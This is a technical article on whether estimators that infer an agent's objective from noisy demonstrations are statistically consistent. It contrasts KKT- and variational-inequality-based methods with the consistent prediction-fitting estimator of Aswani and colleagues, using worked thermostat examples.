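# Statistical consistency of reward learning from noisy demonstrations

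## Learning an objective from behaviour, and what consistency means

Reward learning from demonstrations is the problem of inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour. The demonstrations are decisions, or whole trajectories, of an agent that the analyst assumes is optimising something. The objective is the function that the agent's choices maximise (a reward) or minimise (a cost, which is a reward with its sign reversed). *Inverse Optimization* (Chan, Mahmood and Zhu, 2021) surveys uses that include estimating travellers' preferences between routes and the clinical objectives behind medical treatments.

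Real demonstrations contain errors, so a central question about any such method is whether the estimated objective approaches the true one as demonstrations accumulate. Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it does. One popular and fast family of estimators is not consistent when the data are noisy.

### The forward and the inverse problem

Consider a person who sets the air-conditioning in an office. Aswani, Shen and Siddiq (2015), in *Inverse Optimization with Noisy Data*, who later fitted their model to records from a university building, describe the choice as the minimisation of

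θ₁(x − 76)² + (x − θ₂ − u)², with x between 70 and 76.

Here x is the thermostat setting and u is the outside temperature, both in degrees Fahrenheit. The first term penalises settings below 76, which use more energy. The second penalises distance from the occupant's preferred indoor temperature, θ₂ + u, which rises with the outside temperature. The weight θ₁ determines how much comfort the occupant will give up to save energy.

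The forward problem is to find the best decision for a given objective. Without the limits, the minimum is at x = (76θ₁ + θ₂ + u)/(1 + θ₁). Suppose θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = −10. When the outside temperature u is 80 degrees, the occupant picks 73. When it is 90 degrees, the formula gives 78, which is above the limit, so the occupant picks 76.

The inverse problem is to find θ₁ and θ₂ from the recorded settings. The occupant's choice of 73 on an 80-degree day gives one equation, 3θ₁ + θ₂ = −7, which is satisfied by both the true pair and the pair θ₁ = 2, θ₂ = −13. A second record, from a 76-degree day, distinguishes them, because the optimal setting is 71 under the true pair and about 71.7 under the other. Two days are therefore enough if the records are perfect. If they are not, a third day will usually contradict the first two, and there may be no objective under which every recorded setting is optimal.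 Chan and colleagues call methods that require a perfect fit "classical" and methods that allow a misfit "data-driven". A data-driven method needs a loss, which measures how badly a candidate objective fits the records, and much of what follows depends on the choice of loss.

Several fields study this problem under different names. Inverse optimisation, which grew out of operations research, usually treats decisions as solutions of a mathematical programme with explicit constraints. Inverse optimal control deals with a system that evolves over time under the demonstrator's control. *Statistically consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time indefinite linear-quadratic systems* (Zhang and Ringh, 2022) classes it as a kind of system identification, the engineering discipline of fitting models to dynamical systems, in which the analyst knows the dynamics but not the objective. Inverse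 reinforcement learning looks for the reward function in a sequential decision problem, often one with many states. According to Chan and colleagues, its early methods closely resembled inverse optimisation, while its modern ones borrow more from machine learning, using techniques such as maximum likelihood and gradient descent. The boundaries between these fields are loose, and results pass between them. *Dynamic Inverse Optimization under Drift and Shocks* (2025) points out that guarantees in inverse optimal control and inverse reinforcement learning typically concern the quality of the learned behaviour, stability or the amount of data required, and less often whether the data could single out one objective.

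### Optimality conditions

Most methods for the inverse problem rely on optimality conditions, the equations and inequalities that an optimal decision satisfies. For example, if the cost is (x − θ)² and x is unconstrained, the slope must be zero at the minimum, because otherwise a small step in one direction would lower the cost. Setting the slope 2(x − θ) to zero gives x = θ. With several decision variables, the slope must be zero in every direction, which means the gradient is zero. If the cost is convex (bowl-shaped), any point with zero gradient is a minimum.

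Now add the constraint x ≤ 1. If θ = 0.5, nothing changes. If θ = 1.5, the best available decision is x = 1, but the slope there is −1. The cost is still falling when the decision runs into the limit, so the zero-gradient condition fails at the optimum. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions handle this with one extra number per constraint, the multiplier λ:

- Stationarity: 2(x − θ) + λ = 0. The slope of the cost and the push of the constraint cancel.
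- Feasibility: x ≤ 1.
- Sign of the multiplier: λ ≥ 0. The limit can hold x down but cannot hold it up.
- Complementary slackness: λ(x − 1) = 0. The limit pushes only on a decision that touches it.

Complementary slackness leaves two cases. If λ = 0, stationarity gives x = θ, which is feasible when θ is at most 1. If x = 1, stationarity gives λ = 2(θ − 1), which is nonnegative when θ is at least 1. The optimal decision is therefore the smaller of θ and 1. For θ = 1.5, the multiplier is 1, which is also the rate at which the minimum cost would fall if the limit rose slightly. For a convex problem with some point strictly inside its constraints, a decision is optimal exactly when some multiplier satisfies all four conditions with it.

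In the inverse problem, the analyst inserts the recorded decision and solves for θ and λ. A recorded decision of 0.5 implies λ = 0 and θ = 0.5. A recorded decision of 1 allows any θ ≥ 1, each with its own λ. A recorded decision of 1.1 is infeasible whatever the value of θ.

Two broad kinds of estimator can handle a record like the last one. A violation-minimising estimator picks the objective under which the records come closest to satisfying the optimality conditions. A prediction-fitting estimator picks the objective whose optimal decisions are closest to the recorded ones. On perfect data, the two agree whenever only one objective fits.

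### Kinds of noise

A record can fail to be optimal for several reasons, and an estimator that copes with one may fail under another.

Measurement noise is error in the recording of a decision that was itself optimal. The occupant sets 73 and a faulty logger stores 73.4.

Process noise disturbs the system that the demonstrator controls. If an occupant adjusts the cooling every hour and the sun unexpectedly warms the room by a degree, the next adjustment responds optimally to the warmer room. Process noise therefore makes trajectories irregular without making any decision wrong. Zhang and Ringh include both process noise and measurement noise in one model. The next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus a constant drift and process noise, and the record is the state plus measurement noise.

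Decision noise is error in the choice itself. The occupant would be better off with 73 but chooses 75 because it is a round number. Economists and psychologists discuss such departures from the best choice as bounded rationality.

Misspecification is a mismatch between the assumed model and reality. For example, the occupant may care about humidity, which the formula omits. The resulting errors look like noise but follow a pattern, because they are large on humid days and small on dry ones.

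For a single decision, measurement noise and decision noise can both take the form y = x + w, where x is the optimal decision, y the recorded one and w a random error, but their effects differ. If a thermostat's highest setting is 76, a logger can still report 77, so its errors can average out to zero even at that limit. An occupant whose best setting is 76 can only err downwards, so the average error on hot days is negative. The difference is larger in a controlled system, where a mistaken action, unlike a mistaken reading, changes the state from which the demonstrator makes the next choice.

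### Two notions of consistency

Write θ₀ for the true parameter and θ̂ₙ for the estimate from n demonstrations. The estimate is random, because it depends on noisy data. Estimation consistency means that θ̂ₙ converges in probability to θ₀: for every margin ε > 0, however small,

P(‖θ̂ₙ − θ₀‖ > ε) → 0 as n → ∞.

This definition presupposes that a true θ₀ exists, and under misspecification it does not. The second notion, risk consistency, drops the presupposition and asks only about prediction. Let S(u, θ) be the set of decisions that are optimal under θ when the input is u. Aswani and colleagues define the risk of θ as

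Q(θ) = E[min over x in S(u, θ) of ‖y − x‖²],

the expected squared distance from a recorded decision to the nearest decision that θ would make optimal. The inner minimum is there because some objectives have more than one optimal decision. An estimator is risk consistent if Q(θ̂ₙ) converges in probability to the lowest value of Q over all the parameters that the analyst allows. That lowest value is not usually zero. Even the true parameter cannot predict the noise.

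Estimation consistency generally implies risk consistency if predictions vary smoothly with the parameter. The converse fails whenever several parameters predict equally well. Risk consistency also only concerns prediction under the conditions in which the analyst collected the data, because the expectation in Q is taken over those conditions. If the true occupant cares about humidity, a risk-consistent estimator will find the θ₁ and θ₂ that forecast best on days like those in the record, but these values may forecast poorly in a summer when the price of electricity doubles.

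Aswani and colleagues, following a standard statistics textbook, call consistency a minimal requirement for an estimator. Without it, estimates typically cluster more and more tightly around a wrong value as data accumulate. An analyst who judges reliability by how little the estimate moves will grow more confident in that wrong value.

Consistency is a weak requirement. An estimator that returns 7 until it has a million demonstrations, and then switches to a consistent method, is itself consistent. Consistency also doesn't determine how fast the error shrinks as the number of demonstrations, n, grows. For many well-behaved estimators the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times the data. An error that shrinks like 1/log n also vanishes in the limit, but halving it requires squaring the number of demonstrations.

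The definition of consistency allows an inconsistent method to do better in small samples. In one simulated problem with 30 records, Aswani and colleagues measured an average error of 0.228 for an inconsistent method based on the KKT conditions and 0.248 for their own consistent method. With 1,000 records, the errors were 0.024 and 0.006, respectively. The difference at 30 records may be due to chance, since it is small and the consistent method did better with only ten records.

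Consistency also differs from unbiasedness, which requires the estimate to equal the true value on average at every sample size. When estimating a mean, the first observation alone is unbiased but inconsistent, because later data never improve it. Adding 1/n to the average of n observations gives an estimate that is biased at every sample size but still consistent, because the bias shrinks to zero as n grows. Writers on inverse problems sometimes call an estimator "biased" when they mean that its error persists no matter how much data is collected, which makes it inconsistent.

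### Identifiability and normalisation

No estimator can recover an objective that the data do not determine. An objective is identifiable if no other objective in the class would produce the same distribution of data. Identifiability can fail in the constrained problem above. If θ may lie anywhere between 0 and 2, every value from 1 to 2 leads to the same decision, x = 1, so we could not distinguish these values even with a million perfect records. Similarly, in the thermostat example with the parameters used earlier, the occupant chooses 76 whenever it is 86 degrees or more outside, so we would learn very little about the trade-off from heatwave records alone.

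Variation in the input can make θ identifiable. Aswani and colleagues change the cost to (x − θ − u)² and keep the constraint x ≤ 1, so the optimal decision is the smaller of θ + u and 1. If u is sometimes −1 or lower, the constraint has no effect in those cases, and the decision determines θ. A strictly convex objective (one with a single lowest point) is not enough by itself, although Chan and colleagues give it as an example of an assumption that secures identifiability. The cost in the original problem, without u, is strictly convex, but θ still can't be identified.

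Another ambiguity remains however much variation there is. Multiplying a cost f by a positive constant α doesn't change which decision is best, because if f(x) ≤ f(x′) for every alternative x′, then αf(x) ≤ αf(x′) too. Behaviour can therefore reveal the relative weights in an objective but not its overall scale. If all the weights are free, the analyst also has to rule out setting them all to zero, because every feasible decision would then be optimal and any data would fit perfectly. Both problems are usually solved by a normalisation, a convention that fixes the scale. The thermostat model gives the comfort term a weight of 1. Zhang and Ringh set the matrix that weights control effort to the identity when they design their estimator.

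Identifiability belongs to the model and the data, whereas consistency belongs to the estimator. An estimator can be inconsistent on a perfectly identifiable problem.

### A worked set-up

The thermostat can be stripped down to a single unknown. Let x be the occupant's departure from the usual setting, and let u be a signal that is positive when the day calls for a higher setting and negative when it calls for a lower one. The occupant sees u and minimises

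½θx² − ux, with θ > 0.

A larger θ means a larger penalty for departing from the usual setting. Setting the gradient, θx − u, to zero gives x = u/θ. Fixing the coefficient of ux at 1 normalises the objective. Different values of θ give different decisions whenever u is not zero, so θ is identifiable.

The analyst observes u exactly and records y = x + w, where w is measurement noise. The true θ is 1. The signal u has mean 0 and variance 1, and w is independent of u, with mean 0 and variance 0.25. The optimal decision is therefore x = u, and the following averages hold in the limit of unlimited data:

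| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| E[u²] | 1 |
| E[uy] | 1 |
| E[y²] | 1 + 0.25 = 1.25 |
| Q(1), the risk at the true parameter | 0.25 |

Noise makes up a fifth of the variance in the recorded decisions. The problem has no constraints, so its optimality conditions reduce to the equation θx = u. At θ = 1, the true decision x satisfies this equation exactly, while the recorded decision y leaves an error of w.

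## Why minimising violations of optimality conditions can fail under noise

In the thermostat set-up, no single θ makes every noisy record satisfy θy = u. In the simplest form of violation minimisation, the error of a record is θy − u, and the estimate is the θ that minimises the average squared error. Researchers in optimisation, control and robotics have built versions that handle constraints and whole trajectories.

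### How the methods measure a violation

Keshavarz, Wang and Boyd, in *Imputing a Convex Objective Function* (2011), apply the KKT conditions directly. They assume that the analyst knows the constraints and that the cost is a weighted sum of known functions, f = α₀f₀ + α₁f₁ + …, with unknown weights. A recorded decision then has four residuals, which measure how far it is from satisfying each condition:

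- Inequality residual: how far the decision lies beyond a limit.
- Equality residual: how far it misses any equation that decisions must satisfy.
- Stationarity residual: the gradient of the cost plus the push of the constraints, which should cancel.
- Complementary slackness residual: each multiplier times the distance between the decision and the corresponding limit.

The inequality and equality residuals depend only on the data. The method therefore chooses the weights, together with a set of multipliers for each record, to minimise a penalty on the other two residuals, such as the sum of their squares. Both are linear in the weights and multipliers, so the minimisation is convex and standard software can find the global minimum. The analyst rules out all-zero weights by normalising, for example by fixing α₀ = 1. Keshavarz and colleagues call an objective "consistent" if every record is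 optimal under it, which is different from the statistical consistency of an estimator.

Bertsimas, Gupta and Paschalidis (2013), in *Data-Driven Estimation in Equilibrium using Inverse Optimization*, start from another form of the optimality conditions, called a variational inequality. If x* minimises a convex cost F over a convex set of feasible decisions, then

∇F(x*)ᵀ(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every feasible x.

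The condition means that no feasible move away from x* initially lowers the cost. For each recorded decision y, the method replaces the zero on the right with −ε, then chooses the cost function that makes the ε's across all records as small as possible. Because a convex function lies on or above its tangents, ε is an upper bound on the suboptimality of y, which is its cost minus the lowest feasible cost.

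The inequality has to hold for every feasible x, and there are usually infinitely many. It is enough to check the worst one, and duality theory replaces the search for it with a few inequalities in extra variables. If the constraints are linear and the cost is linear in its unknown parameters, the estimation can become a linear programme. The same approach works for equilibria, where each agent optimises in response to the others. Bertsimas and colleagues use it to estimate demand from the prices of competing firms, and to estimate congestion costs from traffic counts.

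For trajectories in continuous time, the relevant conditions come from Pontryagin's minimum principle. Johnson, Aghasadeghi and Bretl, in *Inverse optimal control for deterministic continuous-time nonlinear systems* (2013), consider a system whose state s changes at the rate f(t, s, a) when the demonstrator takes action a. The demonstrator minimises the integral of cᵀφ(t, s, a) over time, where the functions φ are known and the weights c are not. The principle introduces a costate p(t), which acts as a multiplier for the dynamics at each instant. With H = cᵀφ + pᵀf, an optimal trajectory satisfies

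dp/dt + ∂H/∂s = 0 and ∂H/∂a = 0

at every instant. Once the analyst inserts the recorded states and actions, the left-hand sides are linear in c, p and dp/dt. Minimising the integral of their squares is then a linear-quadratic control problem in its own right, with c and p as the state and dp/dt as the action. Solving it takes one Riccati equation (the differential equation that gives the optimal feedback rule in such problems) and one least-squares calculation.

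*Inverse KKT* (Englert, Vien and Toussaint, 2017) addresses robot motions that involve contact, such as opening a door. The cost is a weighted sum of squared features, such as the distance between the robot's hand and an object. The method squares the stationarity residual and eliminates the multipliers algebraically, using only the constraints active in the demonstration. This leaves the part of the cost gradient that those constraints cannot cancel. Its squared length is wᵀΛw, where w contains the weights and Λ is a matrix computed from the demonstrations. The method minimises wᵀΛw over non-negative weights that sum to 1. Each new demonstration only adds to Λ, so the number of unknowns doesn't grow with the number of demonstrations.

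### Why the methods became popular

A prediction-fitting method usually has to solve the forward problem again for each objective it tries, whereas a violation-minimising method never solves it. For a robot or a road network, each solution may require a large computation.

Johnson and colleagues compared four methods on randomly generated linear systems with quadratic costs, averaging over 50 trials. Their residual method took 4 seconds and estimated the weights with an average error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. A prediction-fitting method by Mombaur and colleagues took 280 seconds, solved 129 forward problems and had an average error of about 0.07. Two other methods, which compare summary features of the trajectories, took 68 and 117 seconds and had errors of 0.17 and 0.70.

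This accuracy isn't surprising, because the records were perfect. If the model is right and the records are exact, the true objective makes every residual zero. If the residuals also determine the objective uniquely, the method must find it. Johnson and colleagues state that they assume perfect measurements and leave noisy data to future work.

The examples in Keshavarz and colleagues' paper also contain no measurement noise. In one, a simulated consumer chooses quantities of five products at 200 different sets of prices. The choices are exactly optimal, and the method has a 6% error on new data because it fits a quadratic utility function to a consumer whose true utility is not quadratic. Englert and colleagues appear to concede, in a rather garbled passage, that a probabilistic alternative works better on noisy and suboptimal demonstrations.

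### The bias in the running example

With noise, the average squared gradient in the thermostat set-up converges to

E[(θy − u)²] = 1.25θ² − 2θ + 1.

This is smallest at θ = E[uy]/E[y²] = 1/1.25 = 0.8, whereas the true value is 1. We can find the source of the error by substituting y = u + w, which holds because the true θ is 1:

θy − u = (θ − 1)u + θw.

The signal u and the noise w are independent, so the expected square is (θ − 1)² + 0.25θ². The term (θ − 1)² measures the candidate's error and is smallest at θ = 1. The term 0.25θ² comes from the noise and shrinks as θ falls toward 0. At θ = 1, (θ − 1)² is flat while 0.25θ² is still rising, so a slightly smaller θ gives a lower total. The same argument applies to any positive noise variance.

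More data do not help, because additional records bring the average closer to a curve whose minimum is at 0.8. If the signal and the noise are normally distributed, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.4/√n, which is 0.04 for 100 records and 0.004 for 10,000. An analyst with 10,000 records would be very confident that θ lies between 0.79 and 0.81.

Statisticians call this problem errors in variables. Minimising (θy − u)² regresses u on y, which treats y as exact and attributes all the error to u. In the thermostat data, u is exact and the error is in y. Noise in the explanatory variable of a simple regression, here y, pulls the estimated coefficient towards zero.

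Minimising suboptimality reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. (The variational-inequality method itself needs limits on x. Without them, ε is infinite whenever the gradient isn't zero, so the natural comparison is with the suboptimality that ε bounds.) The cost of y minus the lowest possible cost is

(θy − u)²/(2θ) = (θ/2)(y − u/θ)².

Its expected value is 0.625θ − 1 + 1/(2θ), which is smallest at θ = √(1/1.25) ≈ 0.894. The right-hand side of the equation helps explain the remaining bias. It is the squared distance between the recorded decision and the predicted one, u/θ, multiplied by θ/2. The same distance therefore adds less to the loss when θ is small, because a small θ means a flatter cost. Without the factor θ/2, the loss would be the squared prediction error, which would be smallest at the true value of 1.

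The size of the bias depends on the amount of noise:

| Variance of the noise (signal variance 1) | Limit when minimising the squared gradient | Limit when minimising suboptimality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.894 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.707 |

Neither estimator is risk consistent in this example. With θ = 0.8, the predicted decision is 1.25u, so every predicted response is a quarter too large, and the risk is 0.3125, compared with 0.25 at the true parameter. With θ = 0.894, the risk is about 0.264.

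For the same occupant and data, the limit also depends on how the cost is normalised, a choice that makes no difference when the data are perfect. Suppose the analyst writes the cost as ½x² − βux, with the unknown β = 1/θ multiplying the signal. The gradient at a record is now y − βu. The noise is no longer multiplied by an unknown, and minimising the squared gradient gives the correct β = 1 in the limit. If the analyst instead puts weights on ½x² and −ux and requires them to sum to 1, the implied θ converges to about 0.889.

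### What the inconsistency proof establishes

Aswani and colleagues state in Proposition 1 that neither the KKT method of Keshavarz and colleagues nor the variational-inequality method of Bertsimas and colleagues is estimation consistent. The proposition covers convex forward problems with an identifiable parameter and zero-mean noise that is independent of the input and the true decision. In Corollary 2, they state that neither method is risk consistent.

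The appendix proves Proposition 1 with a single counterexample, although the proposition's wording suggests that the methods fail on every problem of this kind. An agent chooses x between 0 and 10 to minimise x² − (θ + u)x, and the true θ is 10. The input u is 0 or 20 with equal probability, so the optimal decision is 5 or 10. Noise adds −1 or +1 to the decision with equal probability, so there are four equally common records, 4 and 6 when u is 0, and 9 and 11 when u is 20. For each method, Aswani and colleagues average the loss over these four records and find the θ that minimises it. By the law of large numbers, the estimate converges to this θ as records accumulate. It is about 9.84 for the variational-inequality method and about 6.59 for the KKT method.

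All of this error comes from the records with u = 20. The optimal decision there is 10 for every θ the analyst allows (0 to 10), so these records contain no information about θ and should not affect the estimate. They would not affect the KKT estimate if they were exact, because a multiplier can cancel the gradient without leaving a slackness residual when the decision is exactly at the limit. But the recorded decisions are 9 and 11, each one unit from the limit, so a multiplier of size λ leaves a slackness residual of size λ. For θ above 2, these two records together add θ² + 4 to the loss, which pulls the estimate down. Without them, both methods would converge to exactly 10.

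The variational-inequality method does better here because it gives these records much less weight relative to the informative ones. For θ above 2, it assigns no loss to the record of 11, even though 11 is infeasible.

The counterexample shows that convexity, identifiability and well-behaved noise don't guarantee consistency, but it doesn't tell us how often the methods fail or by how much.

The proof of Corollary 2 has a gap. It shows that, in this example, an estimation-consistent method is also risk consistent. The corollary needs the converse, that a method that misses the true parameter also predicts worse than necessary. Calculating the risk directly shows that the conclusion still holds for the example. The risk is 1 at the true parameter, about 2.45 at the limit of the KKT method and about 1.003 at the limit of the variational-inequality method. Both methods are inconsistent, but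 an analyst who only wanted predictions would hardly notice the difference between 1 and 1.003.

Later authors have sometimes read the result more broadly. Zhang and Ringh (2023), in *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators*, cite it as proof that methods based on the KKT conditions or Pontryagin's principle are inconsistent, and conclude that such methods are not robust to process noise or measurement noise. The counterexample doesn't prove this much, because it involves a single decision with measurement noise.

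The extension is plausible for trajectories with noisy measurements, because in a quadratic control problem the gradient multiplies the recorded states by unknown weights, just as θ multiplies y in the thermostat example. Process noise is different because it doesn't make any decision suboptimal. Keshavarz and colleagues simulate a control system with random disturbances at every step, but they pair each action with the exact state in which the controller chose it, so the disturbances don't corrupt the records.

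Aswani and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to how the methods measure error. The methods measure how far a recorded decision's cost exceeds the minimum and how far the decision violates the constraints, whereas noise shifts the decision itself. The two differ because the effect of a given shift on the cost depends on the objective, which the analyst is trying to find. Aswani and colleagues add that the distinction is most apparent and most critical in problems with constraints, but the thermostat example shows that it can also matter in a problem without any.

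### When the noise averages out

For some problems the method is consistent. Consider the cost ½x² − (θ + u)x without constraints. The optimal decision is θ + u, and the gradient at a record is y − θ − u. If θ₀ is the true value, this equals (θ₀ − θ) + w, and its expected square is

(θ₀ − θ)² + Var(w).

Changing θ shifts the cost curve sideways without flattening it, so no choice of θ can reduce the effect of the noise. The noise therefore adds the same amount to the expected violation for every θ, and the minimum is at θ₀. The gradient here is also exactly the prediction error, so minimising violations gives the same estimate as fitting predictions. Aswani and colleagues use the same problem, with the cost doubled, as a special case in which their own estimator is easy to compute. This problem meets the stated conditions of Proposition 1, so the proposition doesn't hold for every problem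 that meets them.

Adding the constraint 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 brings the bias back. Suppose the true θ is 0.5, u is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the noise is −0.2 or +0.2 with equal probability. The optimal decision is 0.5 when u is 0 and 1 when u is 1, because the constraint rules out the unconstrained optimum of 1.5.

To calculate the KKT loss for a record, let g = y − θ − u be the gradient. If g is negative, the cost falls as x rises, and the relevant limit is 1. If g is positive, it is 0. Let d be the distance between the record and that limit. A multiplier λ can cancel part of the gradient, but it leaves a slackness residual of λd. The best compromise minimises (|g| − λ)² + λ²d², and the resulting loss is

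g²d²/(1 + d²).

The loss is zero when d is zero, however large the gradient is, but it increases with the square of the gradient when the record is slightly off the limit. For records with u = 1, a lower θ makes the gradient smaller on average, so these records lower the estimate even though every θ between 0 and 1 predicts the same decision for them. The estimate converges to about 0.448.

The bias gets worse when the agent would like to go further beyond the constraint. Suppose u is 3 instead of 1 on the occasions when the agent stops at the limit. The optimal decisions, the noise and the recorded decisions stay the same, but the true multiplier rises from 0.5 to 2.5, so a recording error of 0.2 produces a slackness residual five times as large as before at the true parameters. The estimate converges to about 0.207.

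These examples suggest a rule. A method that minimises squared residuals is safe if the noise adds the same expected amount to the loss under every candidate objective. For measurement noise that has mean zero and is independent of the input and the true decision, this holds when:

- The gradient at a record has the form Hy − m(u, θ), where the matrix H is known and constant and the function m contains all the unknown parameters.
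- The problem has no inequality constraints, or they are so far from the records that they make practically no difference.
- The parameter is identifiable from the gradient conditions.

The noise then contributes E[‖Hw‖²], which doesn't involve θ. Equality constraints with known linear coefficients do no harm, because their multipliers have no slackness residual.

H has to be constant as well as known. With the cost ¼x⁴ − (θ + u)x, the gradient at the observed decision y is y³ − θ − u, and no unknown factor multiplies the noise. But the noise does not average out, because the gradient is nonlinear in y. If the noise w is symmetric, the average of y³ for a given true decision x is x³ + 3x·Var(w), so the estimate converges to θ₀ + 3·Var(w)·E[x].

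These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since errors can happen to cancel. In both constrained examples, the records from the middle of the range alone would give the right answer, because the noise and the limits are symmetric around the true decision.

### Where the methods remain useful

Some demonstrations have almost no measurement noise, particularly when the demonstrator is software. Keshavarz and colleagues imitated a controller that plans many steps ahead and has to solve a large optimisation problem each time it acts. From 100 steps of its behaviour, they estimated a cost function for a simpler controller that plans only one step ahead. Over 1,000 simulated steps, the average cost was 173.0 for the original and 173.4 for the imitation. They wanted similar performance from less computation, so the estimated function didn't have to be the true one.

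Bertsimas and colleagues also say they don't aim to recover the true parameters. They want a model with good predictive power, and they prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that leaves small ε's on the existing data will also tend to leave small ones on new data. They combine this with a known theorem that if the curvature of the cost is at least γ everywhere, a feasible decision with shortfall ε lies within √(ε/γ) of the optimum. When the ε's are tiny, the model's predictions must therefore be close to the recorded decisions, even if its parameters are wrong. This is a reasonable defence when the data are nearly exact. With substantial noise, the ε's don't shrink to zero as data accumulate, and neither does the bound. Estimation can also make ε small by flattening the cost, but γ is then small too, so a small ε doesn't guarantee that the predictions are close to the recorded decisions.

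Violation-minimising methods also have a computational advantage. Aswani and colleagues prove that minimising the prediction error is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm can solve all large instances in a reasonable time. When the data are exact, the violation-minimising methods solve the inverse problem in polynomial time. For a large problem, such a method may be the only practical one, and its estimate can serve as the starting point for a slower search that minimises prediction error.

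Finally, the bias may be unimportant when there is little noise and little data. In the thermostat example with normally distributed signal and noise, let σ² be the variance of the noise. Minimising the squared gradient from n records gives a bias of σ²/(1 + σ²) and a standard error of roughly σ/((1 + σ²)√n). The two are equal when n = 1/σ², so the bias becomes the larger error after about 100 records if the noise variance is 0.01, and after about four if it is 0.25.

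## Consistent estimation by fitting predicted behaviour

A prediction-fitting estimator can avoid the bias of violation minimisation. Given records (uᵢ, yᵢ), the estimator of Aswani and colleagues chooses a parameter θ and a noise-free decision xᵢ for each record so as to minimise

(1/n) Σ ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖², where each xᵢ must be optimal under θ when the input is uᵢ.

This is least squares with an optimisation problem in place of the usual regression formula.

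In the thermostat set-up, the optimal decision is u/θ, so the estimator minimises the average of (y − u/θ)². Writing β for 1/θ turns this into an ordinary regression of y on u, whose coefficient converges to E[uy]/E[u²]. The estimate of θ therefore converges to E[u²]/E[uy] = 1, the true value, whereas minimising the squared gradient gave E[uy]/E[y²] = 0.8. The difference arises because the noise affects E[y²] but not E[uy] or E[u²]. The new estimate has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, slightly more than the 0.4/√n of the inconsistent one.

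The estimator also works with constraints. In the counterexample that Aswani and colleagues used against the older methods, the agent always stops at the limit of 10 when u is 20, so those records add the same squared error for every candidate θ and don't affect the estimate. When u is 0, the predicted action is θ/2 and the records average 5, so the estimate converges to the true value of 10, compared with 6.59 for the KKT method.

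The analyst needs exact inputs. If the record of the signal u also contained independent noise of variance 0.25, its recorded variance would be 1.25 and the estimate would converge to 1.25 instead of 1. This would be the errors-in-variables problem again, with the bias in the opposite direction.

### What the theorems guarantee

Aswani and colleagues prove estimation consistency in their Theorem 4. It assumes that:

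- The cost and the constraints are continuous, and convex in the decision.
- The feasible set is closed and bounded, and some point lies strictly inside all the constraints.
- The candidate parameters form a closed and bounded set, and the records have finite variance.
- Each record is an optimal decision plus noise. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the input and the optimal decision.
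- The parameter is identifiable. Every wrong θ must predict a different decision for some inputs that occur with positive probability, and under each θ the optimal decision must be unique for almost every input.

The analyst doesn't need to know the noise distribution. The thermostat set-up doesn't satisfy the second assumption because it puts no limits on x, but Aswani and colleagues say they chose that assumption for simplicity and that more general conditions could replace it.

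Theorem 3 concerns risk consistency and does not need the last two assumptions, so it applies even if there is no true parameter. It does require a strictly convex cost. Theorem 2 does not, but its guarantee is weaker.

The theorems require only that the estimate approach the set of minimisers of the sample loss as the data grow, not that it be an exact minimiser. Any algorithm that achieves this can be used. The theorems give no guarantee for a search that settles in a local minimum far from the global one.

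### Why the estimate converges

Let x(u, θ) be the optimal decision under θ. Since the record is y = x(u, θ₀) + w, the prediction error of a candidate θ is

y − x(u, θ) = [x(u, θ₀) − x(u, θ)] + w.

Squaring this produces a cross term between the bracket and the noise. Its average is zero, because the noise has mean zero and is independent of everything in the bracket. The risk is therefore

Q(θ) = E‖x(u, θ₀) − x(u, θ)‖² + E‖w‖².

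The first term is zero at θ₀ and, by identifiability, positive everywhere else. The second is the noise variance, which is the same for every candidate, so θ₀ is the only minimiser. In the thermostat set-up, Q(θ) = (1 − 1/θ)² + 0.25.

In violation minimisation, the noise adds equally to every candidate's loss only under special conditions on the gradient and the constraints. With squared prediction error, it does so without these conditions, provided the noise has mean zero. If an occupant at the upper limit can only err downwards, the cross term may not vanish, which is one reason why decision noise needs separate treatment.

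Li, Wu and Mao (2025), in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization*, state the same identity for problems with linear objectives. Under this identity, a candidate's risk exceeds the minimum by the average squared distance between its decisions and the true optimal ones.

The analyst minimises a sample average that approximates Q. The law of large numbers makes the average approach Q at any single θ, but the proof requires the two to be close at all candidates simultaneously. Otherwise, in every sample, some badly wrong θ could look best by chance. Under strict convexity, the optimal decision is unique and varies continuously with θ, so the sample loss is also continuous in θ. A standard uniform law of large numbers then applies if the set of candidates is closed and bounded.

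### Jumps in the optimal decision

Without strict convexity, a tiny change in θ can move the optimal decision a long way. In one of Aswani and colleagues' simulated problems, an agent chooses x between −1 and 1 to minimise (θ + u)x. The best choice is 1 if θ + u is negative and −1 if it is positive. If θ + u is zero, every choice is optimal.

Suppose u is 0.3 and the recorded decision is 0.4. The squared error is 0.36 for every θ below −0.3 and 1.96 for every θ above it. At exactly −0.3 the error is zero, because the agent would be indifferent between all decisions, including 0.4. A candidate θ can therefore fit a record perfectly by making the agent indifferent. If u has a continuous distribution, a candidate can do this for only one record, and one record in n hardly affects the average. The uniqueness part of the identifiability assumption excludes problems in which such indifference could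 occur often.

The uniform law of large numbers doesn't apply to a loss with jumps, so Theorem 4 uses an older argument by Abraham Wald. It requires only that the loss at a jump is never higher than its values just beside the jump, which holds here. Each wrong θ has a neighbourhood so small that, even if its best-fitting member is chosen separately for each record, the average fit is worse than that of the true θ₀. Finitely many of these neighbourhoods cover every candidate outside a small ball around θ₀. With enough data, every candidate in them fits worse than θ₀, so the estimate must lie in the ball.

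Wald's argument shows that the estimate approaches the best parameter, but this doesn't guarantee good predictions near a jump. Suppose that in the same model u is always 0 and the agent, for reasons outside the model, always chooses 0.5. The best-fitting parameter is θ = 0, which makes every choice optimal, including 0.5. An estimate of 0.001 predicts −1, with a squared error of 2.25. The estimates can therefore converge to 0 without their risk ever improving.

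Aswani and colleagues smooth the jumps by accepting nearly optimal decisions. A decision is ε-optimal if its cost is within ε of the minimum and it violates no constraint by more than ε. In the example with u = 0 and ε = 0.1, a positive θ allows every decision from −1 up to −1 + 0.1/θ (ignoring the slight loosening of the limits). The upper end rises from −0.9 at θ = 1 to 0 at θ = 0.1 and 1 at θ = 0.05. Because the range widens gradually as θ falls, the loss no longer jumps.

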